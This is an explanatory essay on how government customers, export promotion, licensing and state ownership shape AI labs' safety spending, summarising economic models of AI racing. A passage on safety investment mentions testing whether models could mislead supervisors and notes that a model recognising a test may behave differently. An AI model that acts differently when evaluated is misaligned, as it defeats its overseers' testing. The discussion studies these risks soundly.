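# How government customers and national champion policies affect safety competition among AI labs

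## What are anchor customers, national champions and safety competition?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Governments buy from these labs, help them sell abroad, decide which of their products may be exported, and write the rules they work under. These dealings affect how many labs there are, which ones last, and how much money and time they put into keeping their models from doing harm. People disagree about whether the labs end up more careful or less. The question is hard partly because a government is usually made up of several actors with different aims.

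In the autumn of 2026, one US government department was preparing to recommend Anthropic to foreign buyers while another was defending its decision to shut the company out. The Wall Street Journal reported on November 15 that the Trump administration planned to name more than two dozen American companies, including Anthropic, as AI "national champions" to help them win foreign business against Chinese rivals (summarized in Stan, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, 2026). Seven weeks earlier, a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a US legal finding that bars a supplier's products from some or all government systems (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic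 Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

The two departments had already contradicted each other in public. In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", and a day later the Pentagon official Emil Michael posted that the company was still a designated risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Some of this may be disarray, but the two departments also have different relationships with the lab.

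The Pentagon deals with Anthropic as a buyer, and its quarrel is over what the buyer may do with the product. Commerce acts as a promoter. Its export program, set up under a July 2025 executive order, groups American chips, models and applications into packages that US commercial diplomats offer to foreign governments from a "menu". The chosen packages get priority in government-to-government talks, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, as Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reported. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's newer term for AI.)

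Commerce is also a licensor, which approves or refuses particular products or shipments. In June 2026 it lifted export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). At least for chips, Commerce is a regulator as well, writing rules for a whole class of firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, among others. The bureau is part of Commerce, as is the International Trade Administration, which runs the export program. The program announced its first packages in the same week of November that the bureau issued its chip rule.

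The state may also become an owner. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) listed government investment among the benefits for companies in the export program, along with federal loans and faster licensing. The US government already became a part-owner outside the labs in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

Each of these roles has its own measure of success. A buyer wants a product that works on its terms, a promoter wants deals, and a licensor worries about what leaks to adversaries. A regulator is supposed to answer for harm to the public, and an owner cares about the share price. The same decision by a lab can therefore please one and anger another.

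### Patronage, anchor customers and champions

State patronage means anything of value that a government gives selected firms: contracts, finance, licenses, diplomatic help, legal protection or equity. A tax cut for every company is not patronage, because it isn't selective. Much patronage never appears in a budget, so a firm can be indebted to a government without receiving any public money. For example, when an American firm bids for a foreign contract, the Commerce Department's Advocacy Center can lobby the foreign government on its behalf. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits this work with more than $383 billion in deals since January 2025. That is the department's own attribution, and American firms would presumably have won some of those deals without help.

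An anchor customer is a buyer whose early, large or dependable orders make a supplier's investment worthwhile. NASA played this part for the rocket company SpaceX. In December 2008 it ordered twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station for $1.6 billion, at a time when SpaceX had put one small rocket into orbit and the larger rocket for the job had never flown. The test is what the supplier would have done without the orders. A government can spend heavily with a firm and anchor nothing, if private demand would have paid for the same investment anyway; or it can anchor one product, say a version of a model for classified networks, at a company that would thrive without it. (The export program has "anchor members", which invites confusion. These are the companies that lead each group of sellers, as IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) explained, and they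 are not customers at all.)

A national champion is a firm that a government favors at home or abroad because it considers the firm's success a national interest. Airbus is the standard case, though several nations share it. France and Germany founded the aircraft maker in 1970, and Spain and Britain joined later, because they did not want to leave the market for large airliners to American manufacturers. The four governments lent it money to develop new aircraft, with repayment tied to sales, and the French, German and Spanish states still own about a quarter of the company.

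The American export program uses nearly the same idea. The American AI Exports Program's website describes reviews of proposals for "national interest designation", and the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* promises that US officials will present the designated packages to buyers. This kind of champion status brings help in finding customers but does not bring orders, and IANS noted that selection is not an export contract. An anchor customer supplies revenue, so it can readily make demands about the product. A promoter has less influence over the firm, though it can withdraw its support.

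An older, stricter definition of "national champion" ties the status to a firm's dominance and market power. Sitaraman and Pascal use it in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a policy paper that argues for publicly owned AI alongside private labs. By that definition, a list of more than two dozen champions is odd, since they cannot all dominate. The looser definition fits the 2026 policy better, but the stricter one is a reminder to check whether the policy leaves the favored firms with fewer rivals.

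### What safety investment consists of

Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that a lab spends, and the delay it accepts, to reduce the chance or the harm of accidents and misuse. Much of it goes into testing before release, when staff and outside experts try to establish whether a new model could break into a computer network, mislead the people supervising it or help a novice make a pathogen. Labs also guard against misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs, and employing people to watch for suspicious accounts. These safeguards use computing power on every request, and they irritate paying customers when they mistake legitimate use for misuse.

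Labs also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines and remove its safeguards. To prevent this, labs restrict which employees can access the weights and secure the data centers, which slows down their own researchers. Alignment research is work on getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend, and on noticing when they don't. Its payoff is uncertain, and rivals also benefit from whatever a lab publishes. Finally, a lab can delay a release or a training run until it understands the risks better. Delay isn't recorded as an expense, but the lab loses sales and standing while a competitor is on the market.

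A buyer can observe surprisingly little of this. The obvious thing to look at is the record of accidents, and for rare disasters the record is nearly useless. Take two labs, one with a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and another with a 2 percent chance. The first has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, the second about an 82 percent chance. A clean decade is therefore only weak evidence about which lab a buyer is dealing with, although one of them is twice as dangerous. (NASA had it easier. Cargo either reached the station or it didn't.)

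Test results are better evidence, but the lab usually chooses the tests and how hard to push, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Good results can therefore reflect weak testing rather than a safe model. Labs keep details of the security around their model weights secret because a full description would help thieves. Spending figures also mislead, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab can count the cost as either safety or product spending. An outsider also has trouble telling whether a delay means the lab is cautious or slow.

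Better-informed buyers would help with part of this. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a government with AI specialists on its own staff could judge private AI services more accurately than one that contracts such work out. Specialists can rerun a test or probe a safeguard, but they would still have few rare events to learn from, and they will not be able to prove some of what they learn to a court. Economists call a quality non-contractible when it matters to the buyer but nobody can specify and prove it well enough to enforce it.

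### How patronage could reach safety

Safety competition is rivalry in which labs gain or lose business, licenses, staff or reputation because of how safe they are. It can reward less safety as well as more. If an important customer prefers the model that refuses least, the lab that removes its safeguards wins the order. State patronage can push this rivalry in either direction through four channels: what the buyer demands, which labs survive, who bears the losses from an accident, and who writes and enforces the rules. One government action often works through several of these channels. A supply-chain risk designation, for example, shows every lab what the buyer wants and also reduces the designated lab's revenue.

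A large government customer can ask for things that ordinary customers would not think of. Intelligence agencies know who is trying to steal model weights and can insist on protection against them. They can also test models on classified material that a lab could not otherwise obtain. Once a lab has built a protection for one demanding buyer, extending it to everyone else may cost little. Where suppliers have few other buyers, the government has monopsony power, meaning it can set terms, and it could make safety a condition of sale.

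It could also use that power to get safeguards removed. An any-lawful-use term lets the government use a model for anything legal, even if the lab's usage policy forbids it, and a lab that wants the contract has a reason to agree. A military buyer may see a restriction as a defect. ABC News reported that the appeals court majority accepted the Pentagon's view that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in operations. If the office that signs the contract would not itself suffer from the accidents that a safeguard prevents, it will tend to demand speed and capability.

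Government patronage can change the average level of safety by affecting which labs grow, even if no lab changes its conduct. Suppose careful labs refuse some government terms that careless labs accept. The careless labs then get the orders, hire more people and train bigger models, while the careful ones shrink. If the government instead picks suppliers for their caution, a dependable contract can sustain a slow, careful lab through years when faster rivals take the private market.

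The number of labs that survive also affects safety. With fewer labs competing, each may feel less pressure to release early, and inspectors have fewer labs to visit. But a government with only two possible suppliers would find it hard to drop one for bad behavior, and customers and staff who dislike a lab's practices have fewer alternatives. It is not yet clear how selective the export program is, though so far it has been less selective than government support for Airbus was. Groups of companies had filed 78 applications when the first round closed, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). In November Commerce designated 33 groups, led by 19 different companies by IANS's count, and then announced a second route for single deals.

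Suppose an accident would cost a lab $10 billion in damages and lost business, and the lab expects the state to cover $6 billion of that. The lab then expects to lose only $4 billion, so it will do less to prevent the accident. Taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss is called moral hazard, and the expectation of rescue behind it is called a soft budget constraint.

But patronage also gives the lab something to lose. If government business is worth $8 billion in future profit and an accident would end it, the lab has $12 billion at stake, more than it had with no patron. Economists call this future profit the lab's franchise value. The lab only risks losing it if the state would really withdraw its business after an accident, and a state whose army or tax office runs on the lab's models may be unable to. Neither sum includes harm to bystanders, which the lab has little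 reason to count unless courts or regulators make it pay.

**Who writes and enforces the rules.** Officials who buy and use AI models learn how the models fail, which could help governments regulate them better. Patronage also lets a government impose safety conditions on firms that no statute covers, by attaching the conditions to a license or a loan long before a legislature passes a law. But patronage may also lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation favors the interests of the regulated firms over the public's. This can happen without bribery, for example when a regulator hesitates to embarrass a company that a minister is promoting abroad.

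Commerce's own position shows how hard it can be to tell good policy from favoritism. The November chip rule requires a license to export advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts chips going to US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. A critic could call the exemption favoritism toward domestic firms, but it is sensible if those firms are less likely to pass chips on to China, the danger the bureau cites. The faster reviews that the export program promises raise the same doubt. Commerce may assign more reviewers to the favored packages, or the reviewers may look less closely, and the letter the applicant receives would not show which.

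## How much do AI labs depend on governments today?

The largest American labs earn very little from government contracts. The best-known awards date from July 2025, when the Pentagon hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build AI agents for combat, intelligence and office work. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025), but the Pentagon can spend far less.

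*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, based on the company's amended filing for its share sale. The Pentagon contract's $200 million ceiling equals 1.2 percent of that quarter's revenue. The ceiling was a larger share when the Pentagon offered the contract, equal to 14 percent of the $1,382 million Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2025. The share fell because Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year.

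Anthropic's executives gave fuller figures in March 2026, when the company sued over its blacklisting, and The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* listed them. Spread over quarters, and set against the third quarter of 2026, they look like this:

| Anthropic's government business | Amount | Per quarter | Share of quarterly revenue |
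|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon award, if the department spends all of it over two years | $200 million | $25 million | 0.15% |
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | over $150 million a year | over $37 million | 0.2% |
| Whole public sector, as expected for 2026 | over $500 million a year | over $125 million | 0.7% |

The executives were trying to convince a court that the blacklisting hurt the company, so they had no reason to understate the damage. But the business they were forecasting was growing fast. Recurring revenue from public sector customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and the company projected that this business would reach multiple billions of dollars over the next five years. Even $4 billion a year would be only about 6 percent of the company's revenue at the third quarter's pace.

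Anthropic doesn't need the state to finance its investment either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Rijo reports that about 250 customers each bring in more than $10 million a year. Losing one the size of the Pentagon would hardly change what the company can afford to train. Anthropic has chosen to give up larger sums. In a statement on the Pentagon dispute, it said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost it several hundred million dollars.

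So the Pentagon was never an anchor customer for Anthropic as a whole, though it may have been one for a single product line. The same statement describes Anthropic as the first frontier lab to put its models on classified networks and the first to provide custom models for national security customers. Hardly any private buyers want a model adapted to classified networks, so without government orders that work, and any safety testing that went with it, would presumably not exist.

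The labs have sold their products to civilian agencies for almost nothing. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, made a deal that offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). OpenAI charged agencies the same, and xAI asked for 42 cents. Anthropic says it has also committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. The labs presumably hope for later contracts, officials who get used to their products, or goodwill. Each of those hopes gives the government some influence that revenue figures don't capture.

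The four labs with Pentagon awards differ greatly in size. The $200 million ceiling on each award is less than 0.1% of the 2024 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was $350 billion. xAI reportedly took in $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, so for xAI the same ceiling was worth almost two quarters of sales. xAI has since merged with SpaceX, which has large contracts with NASA and the Pentagon, and a threat to the launch business could influence decisions about the AI business even if the AI contract were trivial. Other labs could face similar pressure indirectly, because they rent computing power from companies like Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud alone.

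The Pentagon has been spreading its orders across more AI labs. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. In late February 2026, as the Pentagon's relations with Anthropic broke down, OpenAI agreed to supply the department's classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the department had, by its own count, moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". The count comes from one side of the dispute, but if it is roughly right, a lab can lose most of its military work within four months, and the Pentagon is less locked in to its suppliers than one might expect.

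### Licenses and bans

The government's legal powers matter much more to these labs than its purchases do. In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the company described this in its prospectus.

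An export rule took a product away even from customers in Ohio, probably because a lab can identify accounts but not the citizenship of each user. US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, and one corporate account may have users in thirty countries. If a lab can't quickly separate users by citizenship, switching the model off is the only safe way to comply.

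Anthropic's quarterly revenue at the time averaged about $127 million a day. If the two models brought in half of that, a week without them would have put about $440 million of sales at risk, more than twice the ceiling of the Pentagon award, although some customers would have used older Claude models instead. The Commerce Department needed no contract with Anthropic to put those sales at risk, and it spent nothing.

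Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the restrictions, according to Fortune. Commerce lifted them later that month. The lesson for labs depends on what persuaded its security reviewers. If Anthropic had to demonstrate its safeguards, every lab with a powerful model has a strong new financial reason to build good ones, but if access to officials decided the matter, labs have a reason to hire lobbyists. The prospectus warns that similar restrictions could return.

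A ban on government use can also reduce a lab's sales to private companies. Anthropic's executives expected to lose slightly more than $150 million a year in recurring revenue tied to Defense Department contracts, but they told the court that the government's actions could cost the whole business "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Most of the difference comes from other companies' caution. The executives thought revenue from firms that depend on the Defense Department could fall by 50 to 100 percent, because those firms might drop Claude to be safe. The Standard lists one case in which a partner replaced Claude with a rival model in a Food and Drug Administration project, which eliminated more than $100 million in expected business.

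Those were forecasts by a plaintiff, and the company then grew very quickly. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. The blacklisting may still have cost it billions by slowing that growth. Anthropic still treats the dispute as a risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned in the filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts, whoever wins in court. The company also warned that selling to agencies carries a more general risk, because the government may change its view of the company.

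Labs' need for computing power also gives the government leverage over them. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and the Commerce Department decides where advanced American chips may go. The November chip rule also restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under a US arms embargo (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule's exemption for American companies keeps the burden mild today, but Commerce can tighten the conditions under which labs expand abroad.

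### Export promotion

It is hard to put a dollar value on the American AI Exports Program. Applicants had from April 1 to June 30, 2026 to propose packages, each covering every layer of the technology, from hardware and data to security and applications. The 33 packages that Commerce designated on November 16 were 42 percent of the applications. Mondaq set out the four grounds for choosing:

- compliance with the program's requirements
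- potential to advance the goals of the executive order behind it
- national security posture, including export control, end use and cybersecurity
- cybersecurity architecture and alignment with standards

Two of the four headings concern security, so a consortium that protects model weights carelessly might lose out. None mentions testing how a model behaves. A lab could make its model much harder to misuse and gain nothing under these headings, unless a reviewer interprets the phrase "other risk mitigation considerations" in the third heading broadly.

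Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among the 19 companies that lead packages. Salesforce leads another. Stan reported that Salesforce's package runs on its own cloud architecture and combines data management from Informatica with AI agents, which can use models from Salesforce or other companies. A frontier lab can thus benefit from the program by supplying a model for another company's package. The lead company deals with the officials and the foreign buyer, and the lab gets paid when its model is used.

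Commerce has avoided guaranteeing the program's benefits. Designated packages only "may receive" them, according to Mondaq. The International Trade Administration likewise offers "priority consideration" on export controls and "facilitated access" to financing tools, but doesn't promise a license or a loan. A supplier can't borrow against these offers as it could against a signed order.

Five months before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program risked approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. They wanted the administration to treat the program as economic statecraft. If Microsoft would have made a sale anyway, it depends little on the government's help, and the government has little leverage over it. That help is probably worth more to smaller companies without offices in foreign capitals. The second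 route, for single deals, may suit them better, because since November 30 they have been able to apply with only the layers a deal requires.

The planned list of "national champions" has more than two dozen firms, but only 19 companies lead packages, so some champions must lead none. For them, the title could mean little more than a favorable mention at trade events. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) reports that the list could include Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and notes that a federal notice makes any export assistance conditional.

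### Shares in the labs

OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government a 5 percent stake, and both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have floated public shareholdings in AI companies. These are still proposals, but if carried out, they would quickly change the financial relationship between labs and the government. A 5 percent stake in a lab worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or 250 times the ceiling of a Pentagon award.

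Such a stake need not bring much control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, while a trust elects a majority of the directors. An owner of 5 percent of the company's stock would have about 2.5 percent of the votes, or slightly more because some business partners hold nonvoting stock. The government would share in the profits but have almost no say as a shareholder. It would keep its powers as a licensor and buyer, so the stake could matter more for the government's motives than for the lab's. Nolan also listed possible nationalization, a far more drastic step than any of these shareholdings, among the political risks that stood out in the filing.

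Funds backed by foreign states already own shares in some American labs. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. These funds can decline to invest again, but they cannot take a model off the American market.

### Labs with fewer other buyers

Outside the United States, public money often makes up a larger share of a lab's resources. The French lab Mistral had annualized revenue of about $400 million early in 2026, so a contract at the Pentagon's $200 million ceiling would equal half a year of its sales. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, owns shares in Mistral. The armed forces ministry has a framework agreement that lets its services use the company's models, and President Macron has urged the French to download its chatbot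 instead of ChatGPT. Still, most of Mistral's capital is private. When it raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML supplied €1.3 billion. The French state may help Mistral most by being a visible customer, since many European banks and ministries want a supplier that the US government cannot cut off.

South Korea awards its support through a contest. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams from fifteen applicants to build "sovereign" models that would reach at least 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign ones. Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the startup Upstage led the teams. The state planned to spend about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million), mostly by providing scarce AI chips, but also data and help with hiring. Under the original plan the ministry would judge the teams every six months and drop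 the weakest, until two remained in 2027.

The ministry made the first cut in January 2026 and dropped two teams instead of one. Teams could earn 40 points from benchmarks, 35 from expert judges and 25 from users. NC AI scored too low. Naver, the country's largest internet company, failed a separate requirement that models be independent, after critics found that its model used a component trained by the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry then added a place for a newcomer and gave it to another startup, Motif Technologies.

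This is a much stronger form of dependence than a Pentagon award creates. LG and SK can pay for their own chips if they lose, but a startup that loses its state-funded chips may have to stop training large models. The ministry also showed that it would enforce a condition against a powerful company. That condition was national origin, but the ministry could in principle have attached the same penalty to a failed safety test. Most safety qualities are harder to check than a component's origin, which a rival can check by comparing published weights.

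Chinese labs vary in how much they depend on state money. Zhipu took about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) from investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in March 2025 alone, while a private hedge fund financed DeepSeek from its profits. Both need the state's permission to operate, because a company must file its model with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The regulator checks, among other things, how the model handles political questions. Chinese labs normally operate under a restriction similar to the one Anthropic faced for part of one month, though the Chinese rules are more about what a model may tell users than about accidents.

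In the Gulf, the state is often an AI developer's founder, owner and customer. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which it launched in May 2025 to build data centers and Arabic-language models. The national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates chairs G42, the country's main AI company, and a state research institute in Abu Dhabi develops the Falcon models. State orders can support almost everything these organizations do. As both owner and customer, the state can require as much caution as it wants, but there may be nobody outside to notice if it doesn't require any.

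By revenue, governments are anchor customers for the Gulf companies and some of the Korean startups, and perhaps for Mistral in defense work. In the United States, they are anchor customers mainly for models on classified networks. A lab with Anthropic's sales can refuse a government contract and keep growing, but it still has to obey export restrictions. Labs will probably depend less on government contracts as their private sales grow, and more on government permission as more capable models give national security officials more reason to impose restrictions.

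## Why would rival AI labs spend money on safety at all?

The largest American labs get nearly all their revenue from private customers, and those customers give them a reason to spend on safety. A bank that puts a chatbot in front of its clients doesn't want it to insult them or invent a mortgage rate. The bank will pay more for a model that makes these mistakes less often, so the lab can earn back some of what it spent on making the model reliable. But labs are also racing to build stronger models, which gives them a reason to hurry and spend less on safety. Government contracts and licenses affect labs that already face both pressures.

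### What customers pay for

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) worked out how much safety a simple market would produce. One lab sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which build it into their products. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, but the lab loses nothing directly.

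Events happen in four steps:

1. The lab decides how much to spend on safety, for example on extra training data that teach the model not to give legal advice.
2. Each agency bargains with the lab over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety training to do with its own data, which suit its business better than the lab's data do.
4. The agencies compete for travelers.

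Because everyone looks ahead, we start from the last step. An accident-prone chatbot effectively raises an agency's cost per booking. If the agency makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall and it sells more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Each agency therefore has reason to spend on safety both to avoid accidents and to win business. The gains in business mostly cancel out across the industry because agencies take customers from each other, so they would spend less on safety if they decided together.

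In Tsoy's equations, the benefit to one agency of cutting its own costs is (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times the benefit to the whole industry, where m is the number of agencies and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the agency's benefit is 2.3 times the industry's.

Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. Each new firm takes sales from the others, and a firm with fewer sales gains less from a safer chatbot. Tsoy found that total safety spending can fall as the number of firms grows, until there are enough customers to make it worthwhile for a lab to do most of the work itself.

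The lab's safety work makes the model more valuable to every agency, but the lab has to split that added value with them when they negotiate the fee. Suppose the lab gets half of the gain through a flat subscription, and the benefit to the agencies grows with the square root of the safety data the lab collects. The lab will then collect only about a quarter of the data that would maximize the combined profits of the lab and the agencies. The agencies would be better off if they all paid for more, but each bargains alone and has no reason to pay for protection that its rivals will also get.

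Tsoy suggests that a government pay for that missing work by subsidizing the lab's safety spending, and recover part of the money by taxing the firms that benefit. The subsidy might not make the chatbots safer if the agencies already do their own safety training, because they cut back as the lab does more. In that case, the chatbots become safer only once the lab provides more protection than the agencies wanted to buy. Fines for accidents increase safety spending by whoever is doing the work, but they also lower profits and may slow adoption.

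Tsoy's main results are for a market with one lab, so they can't show how rivalry between labs affects safety. They also cover only everyday errors, which become rarer as safety data accumulate, and leave out catastrophes, where customer demand for safety is weakest. If somebody used a model to make a pathogen, most of the victims would never have booked a trip with any of the agencies, and no agency would have paid to protect them. Customers will probably pay for a good deal of reliability but very little protection against disasters that mainly hurt other people.

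### What a race does to caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the opposite pressure, to skimp on safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth zero to everyone.

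The teams may also be hostile to each other. Hostility, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), which is the safety level every team chooses. With more teams, each one is less likely to win without the cut, so it has less to lose from reducing safety.

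The paper gives formulas for two more cases, one where each team knows its own capability and one where everybody knows everybody's. With μ at 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
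| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Hostility, extra teams and, more surprisingly, information all increase the risk here. Information does so because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the level of hostility. A fully hostile leader (e = 1) that is ahead by 0.3 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

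Adding more teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than recklessness, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

Patronage can change several of these quantities. Governments can keep a lab in the race with a contract or push one out with a ban. Helping one lab much more than the others changes the size of the lead. In South Korea's contest for state-funded chips, every team learns where it stands. Presenting American labs as a national side against China might make them less hostile to each other and more hostile to Chinese labs. Patronage has little effect on μ, because how much a team can gain by skimping on safety depends mostly on the technology.

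The AI market has not had a single winner so far. Several labs sell models at once, and a lab that loses the lead can regain it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops the winner-takes-all assumption. In its model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, but the rival may still win the larger share of the market. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

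Each of three racing labs gets all the benefit of arriving early but counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the other two bear the rest. Gan calculates that such a lab will delay another month only if doing so reduces the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least 0.083. If one rule set the pace for all three, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

In this calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. With three labs under a common rule, it is 6 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project and tuned the strength of the race to fit it. The direction of the results is more informative than their size, and it agrees with most of what Armstrong and colleagues found.

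Gan also tested what happens if every lab has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, and would fall further if the labs didn't race harder in response. That response is a problem for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Gan expects the labs to keep racing as fast as before.

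Labs might be able to slow down together without being told to. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), profit-seeking firms would do so only if the danger is high, safety research progresses quickly, and the firms care enough about later profits. Even then, if safety research moves almost as fast as development, racing can still be an equilibrium, meaning that no firm gains by slowing down while the others race.

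### Cheap compute and the safety tax

Governments often help labs by making computing power ("compute") cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked whether that makes the labs safer. Each lab in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Labs compete on performance, but higher performance can also make safety harder to achieve. The "safety tax" is the extra cost of an AI model that behaves as its developers intend, compared with an equally capable one that doesn't.

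If a lab doubles both its performance compute and its safety compute, the extra safety compute improves its odds of avoiding a disaster, while the extra performance worsens them. In the model, the odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), where α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures the safety tax, or how much harder models become to make safe as they grow more powerful. If α and β are both 0.5 and the lab starts with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, that chance falls to 74 percent with a high tax (θ = 2) and rises to 83 percent with a low one (θ = 0.5). So a general subsidy for compute helps if the safety tax is low and hurts if it is high.

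If a subsidy for one lab is very large, the other labs can't keep up, and the favored lab can spend its cheap compute on safety. But a moderate subsidy can make safety worse, because the other labs are still close enough to compete and may cut corners to do it. Jensen and colleagues warn against judging ordinary subsidies by intuitions about extreme ones.

In the model, helping the most careful lab improves safety fairly reliably only if that lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the labs differ only a little, helping the careful one can reduce safety overall, because its less careful rival responds by taking more risks. Helping the less careful lab can even be better, because it then feels less pressure to skimp on safety, while the careful lab would skimp less anyway.

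These results are patterns found by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of parameter values, and they haven't been proved. The case for a huge subsidy also depends on the favored lab having no other reason to hurry. A lab that wants powerful AI soon for its own sake might spend the subsidy on getting there faster. Labs in the model value safety only because a disaster would harm them, and the paper notes that the argument doesn't apply to a developer that cares about safety for its own sake.

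### What labs have done so far

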